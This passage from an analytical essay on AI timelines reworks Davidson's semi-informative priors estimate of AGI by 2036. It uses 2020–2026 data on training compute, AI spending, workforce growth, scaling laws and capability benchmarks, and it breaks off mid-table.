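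- Technologies that transformed work and society. Assuming there have been two, he puts the first-trial probability below 1/130.
- Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If they all had a high yearly chance, we should expect an implausible number of transformative inventions each decade. This suggests a limit of about 1/100.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. The data are the best of the four, but he thinks the class is the least informative about AGI.

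Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next sixteen years is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Without the 64 failures it would be 5.1%, so six decades without AGI do little to change the estimate of someone who already expected it to be this hard. The estimate is low mostly because the first-trial probability is low. With the same 64 failures, a first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives a 1.5% chance by 2036, and 1/100 gives 8.9%.

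Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, gives the first-trial probability as 4%. This looks like a mix-up with the chance of AGI by 2036, which would be about 15% if the first-trial probability were 4%.

### Trials as percentage increases

Davidson defines a trial in three ways:

- one calendar year of sustained AI research
- a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI
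- a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop one AI system.

He would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but the largest training run is easier to measure and forecast.

Davidson uses percentages because he is uncertain about the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires. His derivation from Jones's equation assumes that equal percentage improvements in AI are equally likely to produce AGI. He also considers the alternative that equal absolute improvements are equally likely to do so. Each successive 1% improvement would then be more likely than the last to produce AGI, but it doesn't seem to him that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent in that way.

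He also rejects counting single researcher-years because, in an exponentially growing field, that could have made AGI look much more likely after about 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. He doesn't think anyone in 1956 knew enough about how hard AGI would be to favor a particular period like that.

### How fast did other fields grow?

To convert a chance of 1/300 per year into a chance per 1% increase in researcher-years, Davidson asks how fast research effort would have to grow for the calendar rate to be reasonable. He mainly uses the US average of 4.3% a year. A field that grows at this rate gets the same forecast whether he counts years or researcher-years.

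None of his sources directly measures the 11% growth he assumes for AI researchers, and they suggest rates from 3% to 21%:

- AI publications grew 3% a year over the ten years to 2019, and 9% a year from 1980 to 2019.
- Peer-reviewed AI papers grew 11.4% a year over about 20 years. This is the source he prefers.
- If there were 10 AI researchers in 1956, the 22,400 who published in 2019 imply growth of 13% a year.
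- Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew 21% a year between 2011 and 2018.

AI, growing at 11% a year, goes through about 2.5 times as many 1% increases each year as a field growing at 4.3%. Its 64 years of failure therefore count as about 160 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance of success by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

| Yearly growth in AI researchers | Chance by 2036 if other fields grew 4.3% | Chance by 2036 if other fields grew 8.6% |
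|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

The last column uses a growth rate at the high end of those for individual research fields. This reduces Davidson's central estimate from about 8% to 5%, close to the 4% he gets by counting years.

Davidson would ideally use the average growth rate of the research efforts behind his first-trial probability, but he doesn't have that figure, so he substitutes the US average. If his 11 successful examples typically grew 11% a year, as AI does, the correction would disappear.

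### Why 2.5 times the trials only doubles the chance

Faster growth increases the number of past trials as well as future ones. If Davidson counted 40 future trials but kept past trials at 64, the chance by 2036 would be 9.9%. Counting past trials the same way adds 96 failures to those 64 and lowers the chance to 8%.

Past failures offset more of the effect of growth for someone who began by thinking AGI was easy. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, growth of 11% raises the estimate only from 12% to 16%, because 160 failures are very surprising if AGI is that easy. With a probability of 1/1000, the failures are hardly surprising, and the estimate more than doubles, from 1.5% to 3.3%.

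Steady growth, however fast, also cannot raise the estimate above 20%. If AI has always grown at the same rate, the sixteen years to 2036 contain a fifth of all the trials since 1956, whatever that rate is. As the rate rises, the first-trial probability matters less, and the chance of success approaches 20%, the figure Laplace's rule gives.

The calculation assumes that AI research grew 11% a year throughout. If it instead grew 4.3% a year until 2020 and 11% afterwards, the chance would be about 6%, because the sixteen years would contain about 24 typical years' worth of trials. Counting 64 trials in the past and 40 in the future would give 9.9%, but 40 is too many. In a field that has grown slowly, each year's work adds a smaller percentage to the total, and faster growth takes time to raise that percentage.

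### Trials measured in compute

Compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers, but a doubling of compute may achieve less than a doubling of researcher-years. Davidson estimates the difference from an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a test of how well AI recognises images. Over seven years, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 44, equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. At 11% growth a year, total researcher-years would have doubled about once in that time. So he treats one doubling of researcher-years as roughly equal to five doublings of compute.

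Davidson next counts the doublings of compute, starting with what one dollar could buy in 1956 and ending with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and cost around $4.6 million. The price of compute fell by 11 orders of magnitude over that period. Combined with the increase in spending from $1 to $4.6 million, that gives about 59 doublings.

For 2036, he assumes that compute will be another 100 times cheaper and considers two levels of spending on the largest training run:

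- $100 million, which he calls conservative because spending on the largest runs grew more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018.
- $100 billion, which he considers plausible only if earlier investments pay off and make AGI look very profitable. The table of results for this assumption is headed "$100 million" in his report, but the surrounding text makes clear that this is a misprint.

A field growing at 4.3% a year takes about 16.5 years to double its total researcher-years. Each doubling of compute counts as a fifth of that, or 3.3 typical years, so the 59 past doublings count as about 193 years of failure. With $100 million of spending, there would be 11 more doublings by 2036, equivalent to 37 years, and the chance of AGI by then would be 37/(299 + 193 + 37), or 7%. With $100 billion, the same calculation gives about 12%, though Davidson's table lists 13%.

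The average of these is about 10%, only slightly more than the researcher-year estimate. Compute grows far faster than researcher-years, but this method discounts each doubling of compute and, again, counts many more past failures. The discount is very uncertain. If one doubling of compute were worth as much as one doubling of researcher-years, the estimates would be 13% and 22%. If it were worth a tenth as much, they would be 4.4% and 8.1%.

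According to Berg and Ho's figures, the largest known training run as of July 2025 had already used more than half the compute that the $100 million assumption implies for 2036.

### Where the 15% comes from

Davidson's central estimate for compute is 15% because he averages this method with three others that use biology to estimate how much compute AGI needs. Those three start from an estimate that matching the human brain takes about 10^15 operations per second.

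One method gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, about what a brain performs in its first 30 years. Another gives a 50% chance by 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over evolution. The last method spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41, much as Shulman does, and puts the other 20% on larger requirements.

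| Method | Where counting starts | Chance with $100 million | Chance with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with researcher-years | 1956 | 7% | 13% |
| Learning over a human lifetime | 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 10^21 operations | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread over orders of magnitude | 10^21 operations | 15% | 29% |
| Average | | 11% | 20% |

The two methods with the highest estimates start counting failures only once systems use a minimum amount of compute. Davidson reasons that developers will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain to run the first AGI, and will have to run it for at least two weeks to fix its faults, which takes about 10^21 operations. On this view, smaller systems had no chance of being AGI, so their failure is not evidence of how hard AGI is. By 2020 the largest training run used only about 300 times this minimum, which leaves very few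 failures to count.

This explains why the evolution method gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036 in the table than the lifetime method, even though evolution used vastly more compute than a human lifetime of learning and so suggests that AGI is harder to build. The lifetime method starts with a 50% chance of success by 10^24 operations, then has to account for failure over almost all of that range. The evolution method treats nearly its whole range as untested.

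If Davidson used only the methods that start in 1956, his compute estimate would be about 11%. The methods that start late average about 20%. So the gap between his estimates of 4% for calendar years and 15% for compute reflects both the change of unit and the inclusion of methods that start late.

### When did people start trying?

The starting date matters less when trials are calendar years. If Davidson starts counting in 2000, when a computer as powerful as a brain first cost less than about $1 billion, instead of 1956, his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. The starting date matters more when growth is fast and the first-trial probability is high. With researcher-years, a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16% growth, the same change raises the chance from 15% to 25%.

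One could also argue for starting the count in 5000 BC, since people have been trying to automate their work for thousands of years. That would reduce the estimate to 0.2%. But it counts a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research, so Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. With these weights, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3%. Even his calendar estimate therefore needs a correction for effort when it covers periods this different.

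### The combined estimate

Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 8%. He gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and gives 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight on assumptions under which AGI was likely before 2020.

This last step reduces the weight on the assumptions that make growth matter most. In one test, he gave equal weight to a method based on calendar years and one based on compute, which assumed that doubling compute is worth as much as doubling researcher-years. After he accounted for the failure to develop AGI by 2020, the compute method's share of the weight fell to 23%.

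Davidson's low and high estimates are 1% and 18%. They differ in first-trial probability, start date and growth of inputs as well as in unit, so the unit explains only part of the range. Going from years to researcher-years doubles his central estimate, while varying the first-trial probability across his preferred range changes the calendar estimate by a factor of six. On his numbers, correcting for growth is worthwhile, but the choice of reference class matters more.

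### The calendar estimate at the end of 2026

Davidson's estimate counts failures only up to the end of 2020. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, the number of failed years rises from 64 to 70. His formula then gives a chance of AGI of 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, in the ten years to the end of 2036. This figure is a new calculation from his inputs, not one he published.

The estimate falls from 4.2% mostly because fewer years remain before 2036. The chance of AGI in the next year barely changes, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and the chance over the next sixteen years is still about 4.2%. With researcher-years growing 11% a year, the same update gives a 5% chance by 2036.

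Davidson himself made a similar adjustment for readers who thought AI in 2020 was too far from AGI to get there within five years. Assuming no AGI by 2025 lowers his overall estimate from 8% to 4.6%.

### Objections to the trials

Some readers reject the model because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Nobody in 1956 made a single attempt that could have either produced AGI or failed. These readers also deny that early attempts have the same chance of success as later ones. No amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced an electric light bulb, but by the late nineteenth century inventors had many of the materials and ideas they needed, and several had working designs. On this view, the chance of success stays near zero until the prerequisites are in place and then rises steeply.

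Other readers point out that a lot of invention is trial and error. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials for a good filament, and each new one was perhaps about as likely to work as the last. This is a fair reason to assume a constant chance of success during the final search, but not over the whole history of electric lighting.

Davidson uses the trials as a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires, and accepts that AI research isn't literally a series of independent trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 can be read as a claim that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years and a 50% chance within 299. That claim is meaningful even if no event in 1956 counts as the first trial. He also argues, though he admits not conclusively, that a different distribution with the same assumptions about difficulty, past failures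 and future inputs would change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two.

Davidson answers the complaint about early attempts in two ways. First, he starts counting later, once success was possible. This barely changes the calendar estimate, since starting in 1966 gives 4.3%. Second, he supposes that AGI requires several independent achievements. The chance by 2036 is then 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. These figures are higher than 4.2% because, as in his ten-step simulation, he keeps the chance within the first 100 years unchanged, which moves probability from the early decades to later ones.

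Like the simulation, this reply assumes the forecaster doesn't know how much remains to be done. If a forecaster knew that three independent achievements were missing, and gave each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. Davidson deliberately excludes such knowledge, so his replies seem adequate for a starting estimate but not for a final forecast by someone with good evidence about what AI still lacks.

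### Objections to the precision and the evidence

One academic reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability distribution. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both say heads has a 50% chance, but the first has much better grounds. Davidson partly addresses this by combining several sets of assumptions and reporting a range. He also says his results aren't meaningful beyond one significant figure.

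In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) comments on the presentation of Davidson's report. He writes that readers of an ideal mathematical paper can find its assumptions and conclusions at the start, whereas in less ideal ones "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper". This matters for the 15% for compute, because a reader who sees only the summary table could easily attribute all of the increase to growing compute and miss the effect of the late start.

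Another objection is that the same method could make almost any extraordinary event, such as finding the philosopher's stone, look fairly likely. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people searched for it for centuries without success, and most experts think it impossible. Few people work on it now, so trials based on effort would add very little to the estimated chance of finding it.

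Davidson also acknowledges that his model counts only the work AI researchers do, even though a rapid increase in their number is some evidence that earlier research went well. The 8% could therefore be too low, but the earlier surges in fusion funding show that such enthusiasm can be mistaken.

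## How fast AI's money, compute and workforce have grown

Davidson had to guess how fast AI's inputs would grow after 2020. With six more years of data, we can better test the claim that they grow several-fold a year. Compute and the leading developers' research budgets have grown that fast, but the workforce and the capital spending that pays for the chips have grown more slowly.

### Compute

The most widely cited figures are for the largest training runs. Researchers estimate a run's compute either by multiplying the model's size by the amount of data it processed, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and the length of the run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four- to sixfold), or roughly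 10,000-fold in total.

There is much less evidence for the newest models. The largest run in Epoch's summary is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations and released in July 2025. Most leading developers no longer publish the details that either method needs, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on closed models after early 2025. If the trend continued, someone trained a model with about 5 × 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, but outsiders can't confirm this.

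Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, may not have kept to the trend. 80,000 Hours says developers have slowed its growth and put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers reward correct answers. Reinforcement learning was a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and is now the majority. An estimate based only on a model's size and its text data would therefore miss much of the compute in a recent run.

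Longer training also accounts for part of the growth. Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A developer who trains for six months instead of three doubles the size of the run on the same chips. Excluding the increase in training time, the fivefold annual growth falls to about 3.6-fold.

AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, a 2.5-fold increase each year. The number of chips in each machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware costs grew 1.9-fold and power needs doubled. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few large unreported machines could change these rates.

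More recent machines fit the trend fairly well. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips in 2024. By November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. If each chip in the first Colossus was about as fast as an H100, the computing power of the largest site grew roughly 7.5-fold in about two years, or 2.7-fold a year.

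The broadest measure is the computing power of all AI chips. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share from the company's revenue and chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million chips of one generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

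The total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, which fits the threefold growth that 80,000 Hours reports. Epoch AI reported in a November 2026 *Data Insights* entry that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year.

OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the total. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to 400,000 and then 1.7 million, or about fourfold a year. Some of this growth came from OpenAI taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

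### Money

The largest technology companies pay for most of the chips and data centres. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year, or 1.7-fold, and their plans for 2026 imply similar growth. The sums are enormous, and Epoch expects AI capital spending worldwide to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. But the companies' spending is not growing several-fold a year, and Apollo's budget grew faster in its early years, at about 2.2-fold a year.

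Compute can grow faster than spending because chips keep getting cheaper. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Spending that grows 1.7-fold a year therefore buys about 2.5 times as much computing power each year, which matches the growth in chip sales. The growth rate a forecaster finds depends on whether they count dollars or operations.

The figures for the largest training runs are consistent in the same way. Their cost has grown 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in their compute.

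Capital spending is also a poor measure of effort toward AGI, because much of the equipment does other work. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Google's own models for companies. About half of Meta's went to choosing the posts and advertisements people see, according to outside estimates from mid-2025.

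Developers have already committed to more growth in 2027. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. OpenAI also forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025, somewhat slower than before.

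Anthropic has signed a compute contract with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, expected in December 2026. That would be twice Anthropic's monthly spending on all compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so the contract is weaker evidence about its compute spending in late 2027 than its size suggests.

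### Research and serving customers

AI companies use the same chips to develop new models and to run existing ones for customers. Only development counts here as effort toward AGI, although sales help pay for it. If a company's compute triples because three times as many people use its chatbot, its research effort may not have grown.

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale shows unusually clearly how the company splits its compute between R&D and other uses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

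| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

So research compute grew faster than total compute spending, and its share rose from about half to about two-thirds. The last two rows are Tom's Hardware's estimates, because Anthropic doesn't say exactly what free access costs. But even if free access cost nothing in one of the two periods, research compute would have grown 4.5- to 5.5-fold. A bigger problem is that "internal use" includes employees running Claude for work that isn't research.

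Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development, including salaries, in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. That was more than the ongoing research spending of drug companies such as Merck and Eli Lilly.

The company's accounts also suggest that this wasn't one exceptional year. Adding the revenue and operating losses in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives operating costs of $0.6 billion in 2023, $3.4 billion in 2024 and $11.1 billion in 2025, excluding a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Costs therefore grew 5.7-fold in 2024 and 3.3-fold in 2025. By the same calculation, they grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, using the earlier loss from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. These totals include customer service and marketing, so they are only a rough guide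 to research spending.

Anthropic probably grew faster than the field as a whole, because it was catching up with OpenAI and its revenue rose 14-fold in a year. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially, so outsiders still depend on press reports and estimates for its research spending. Such reports can be very inaccurate. Epoch AI used them to estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, but Anthropic's accounts imply $12.6 billion, including the settlement, which explains only about half of the gap.

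Research compute also covers much more than the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on those final runs. The rest paid for experiments, training data generation and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took similarly small shares of research compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers, about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

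The fivefold series for the largest runs therefore tracks perhaps a tenth to a quarter of what developers spend on research compute. Total research compute will grow faster than the series if developers come to need more experiments for each final run, and more slowly if they need fewer. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

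### People

According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Its workforce therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2 a year, depending on when in 2021 the count began. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, each more than tripled their workforce over the same period, growing by a factor of at least about 1.3 a year.

These headcounts probably overstate the growth in research. A company with a successful product needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a fast increase in postings for jobs that bring products to market. Some of the new staff also came from other AI companies, and a researcher who leaves Google for OpenAI raises OpenAI's headcount without adding anyone to the field.

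Publication counts cover more of the field, and the number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. That rate could overstate growth in the workforce if each researcher now writes more papers, or if researchers in neighbouring fields have relabelled their work as machine learning. It could understate that growth if companies now keep more of their research secret.

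80,000 Hours considers doubling times of one to three years for the workforce advancing AI, or growth of 1.3- to 2-fold a year. It finds it hard to separate these people from those selling AI or doing other machine-learning research. The research workforce has grown much faster than in most fields, but even the high end of this range is below the threefold annual growth in compute. Headcounts may become a worse measure of research labour as AI systems do more of the work. Epoch finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

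### How many ordinary research years are in one AI year?

Compute has grown several-fold a year on every measure here, and so has research spending at Anthropic. The largest technology companies' capital spending and the research workforce have not grown that fast. A forecaster who wants to correct a calendar rate for input growth therefore has to decide which input to use.

If each doubling of cumulative effort has the same chance of success, the correction depends on the logarithm of the growth factor. US research effort grows about 4.3% a year on average, so one ordinary research year is one 4.3% increase. Tripling an input takes about 26 such increases (1.043^26 ≈ 3), so a year of threefold growth counts as about 26 ordinary years. A year of 20% growth counts as about four. In general, the number of ordinary years is ln(growth factor)/ln(1.043).

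| Input | Growth per year | Ordinary research years in one AI year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 38 |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–25 | 4× | 33 |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | 3× | 26 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× | 22 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 22 |
| Anthropic's research compute spending, to mid-2026 | 4.9× | 38 |
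| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5× | 30 |
| Capital spending of the largest technology companies | 1.7× | 13 |
| OpenAI's staff, 2021–25 | about 1.8× | 14 |
| Machine-learning papers | 1.4× | 8 |
| AI researchers, as Davidson assumed | 1.11× | 2.5 |

Taking logarithms shrinks the differences between the compute measures. Fivefold growth is twice 2.5-fold growth but counts as only 1.8 times as many ordinary years. Whether growth is measured by compute or by people matters much more. A calendar rate of 2.5% becomes a yearly chance of about 48% if each AI year counts as 26 ordinary years, and about 19% if it counts as eight.

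The higher numbers can reasonably be defended, because the 4.3% comes from Bloom and colleagues, whose measure of effort includes spending on equipment. The closest equivalent for AI is therefore research spending, including chips, which has grown about fivefold at Anthropic. But the right figure would be for the whole field, where spending has probably grown more slowly than at one company that was gaining ground on its rivals.

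The measure also assumes that a dollar spent on chips advances research as much as a dollar spent on people. That assumption is fairly harmless when the mix of the two hardly changes, but in AI, spending on compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers. A researcher with five times the compute may not make discoveries five times as fast. Davidson treats five doublings of compute as worth one doubling of researcher-years. Applying that ratio reduces the 38 years for the largest training runs to about eight.

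Other fields' computing power has grown too, by about 42% a year if it kept pace with chip density. At that rate, those fields would need only about three years to match a threefold increase in AI's compute.

A measure that combines researchers and compute gives a similar answer. If research depends equally on the two, and AI's researchers grow 1.4-fold a year and its compute threefold, one AI year counts as about 3.7 years in an ordinary field whose researchers grow 4.3% a year and whose compute grows 42%. This raises the 2.5% calendar rate to about 9%. If compute had contributed nothing to the ordinary field's research, one AI year would count as about 17 of its years.

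The defensible range runs from about four ordinary years to a few dozen, and most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much extra compute speeds up research. The low end looks more plausible when the base rate comes from fields that already used computers heavily, such as chip design. The high end requires that compute is a very good substitute for researchers and that older fields gained little from it.

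All these conversions also assume that effort has grown steadily for long enough that the cumulative total is growing as fast as the yearly amount. This is nearly true of compute, because a few years of fivefold growth make all earlier compute negligible. It is less true of the workforce, which grew more slowly for decades.

### Davidson's assumptions after six years

Developers have already spent more on a single training run than the $100 million that Davidson conservatively assumed for the largest run in 2036. GPT-4's final training run probably cost about $40 million, according to 80,000 Hours, and Grok 4's used more than 20 times as much compute. At the lowest chip prices and highest efficiency that Denain and Wu assume for other models, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $600 million.

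Chips have also improved faster than he assumed. He expected compute per dollar to grow 100-fold between 2020 and 2036, or 33% a year, but it has grown 49% a year since 2023. In 2025, Grok 4 used about three-quarters of the compute that his conservative case implies for 2036. If fivefold growth could continue, the largest run would reach the compute in his $100 billion case around the end of 2029.

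This error alone doesn't make AGI more likely at a given amount of compute. Davidson's conservative case, averaged over his four methods, implied about an 11% chance of AGI by the time the largest run reached that size. Developers have almost reached it without building AGI, which is mildly disappointing but unsurprising under his model. The faster growth means they are working through his range of possible requirements much sooner than he expected.

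His assumption that the number of researchers would grow 11% a year is harder to check. He based it mainly on the growth of peer-reviewed AI papers. Machine-learning papers have since grown about 41% a year, but they are a narrower category that was probably already growing faster than the rest of AI. The number of researchers has likely grown at a rate between 11% and 41% a year.

But if the number of researchers did grow 41% a year from the start of 2021, after decades at 11%, the six years to the end of 2026 would contain about 29 ordinary years of research, compared with 15 on Davidson's assumption. That is well short of the 49 implied by the table, because growth was slower before 2021.

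Davidson's formula gives about a 14% chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 if the number of researchers keeps growing 41% a year, and about 8% if growth falls back to 11% after 2026. His original assumption gives 5%. The first-trial probability still matters at least as much as the growth rate. The 14% falls to 6% if that probability is 1/1000, the low end of his preferred range, and rises to 21% if it is 1/100, the high end.

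## How AI capability has responded to inputs

AI's record gives some direct evidence of how far extra compute speeds up progress. Researchers have measured how models improve with more compute, and several organisations track what the leading models can do.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates the loss to the inputs that went into training.

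In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power of compute:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

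The researchers used similar methods and varied the inputs, so the differences in loss come from the inputs rather than from time. This is probably the cleanest evidence that more effort, at least in the form of compute, causes AI to improve.

Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a floor of 1.69 in their formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Under this formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. Starting from a model trained with about as much compute as their largest, that lowers the total loss from about 1.93 to 1.86, or 4%.

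### Are these returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that AI models' accuracy improves very slowly as compute increases. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute a model needs grows as the 20th power of its accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above three in problems they consider practical to solve.

Ord sees a similar pattern in finished products. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He points out that in most areas of life, we would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy on a school mathematics competition rises in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute again.

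Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers have already halved the error once by using a million times the compute. He said that halving it again would take another factor of a million, and that a third halving would probably not be feasible.

He argues that AI has made impressive progress per year but not per unit of resources. If he is right, recent progress came largely from the enormous growth in developers' inputs. That supports the objection to calendar rates and suggests that progress would slow sharply if the growth stopped.

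The main reply is that a small reduction in loss can make a model much more useful, and Ord accepts that this is possible. By Kaplan's formula, 70 times the compute cuts loss by only 19%, yet Ord describes a very perceptible leap from each of these GPT models to the next.

One reason could be that errors compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. Halving the chance of error at each step from 1% to 0.5% raises its success rate from 37% to 61%. It also doubles the length of the longest task the model can complete in half of its attempts, from about 69 steps to 138.

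Compounding alone doesn't explain the growth in feasible task length, though. If errors per step fell by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, as loss does, the feasible length of a task would grow by only 12%. Actual growth has been far faster, so either errors on the important steps fell much faster than average loss, or other improvements caused most of the growth.

Returns to compute may also have thresholds. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, considers the compute a model uses to answer a question, where Ord also finds logarithmic returns. A $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, which would justify the extra spending despite the poor average return. The post leaves open whether this happens. OpenAI has since published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026),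 which makes such thresholds more plausible. But the number of manuscripts doesn't show how much the model could have done with less compute.

Ord adds that revenue could grow faster than the technical measures, which would let developers keep paying for larger models despite poor technical returns.

### The return depends on the scale

Loss is a logarithmic measure, so a model with a loss of L is about as uncertain as someone choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. Kaplan's millionfold increase in compute halved the loss from about 6 to 3, which reduced the equivalent number of tokens about twentyfold, from 403 to 20.

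Measures of capability have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the top score has recently grown by about 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra averaged about 16.

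METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase in less than two and a half years. For models since 2024, it doubled every 89 days. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

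The longest horizons are much less certain. METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks can't measure them well. METR had already lowered recent values by up to 20% when it corrected its statistical model in March 2026, and it described its June results as not robust. The recent trend could therefore be faster or slower than eightfold a year.

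The next table compares these measures with the compute of the largest training runs, which has grown about fivefold a year.

| Measure | Change per year | Change per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, by Kaplan's formula | 8% lower | 11% lower |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 15 points higher | about 21 points higher |
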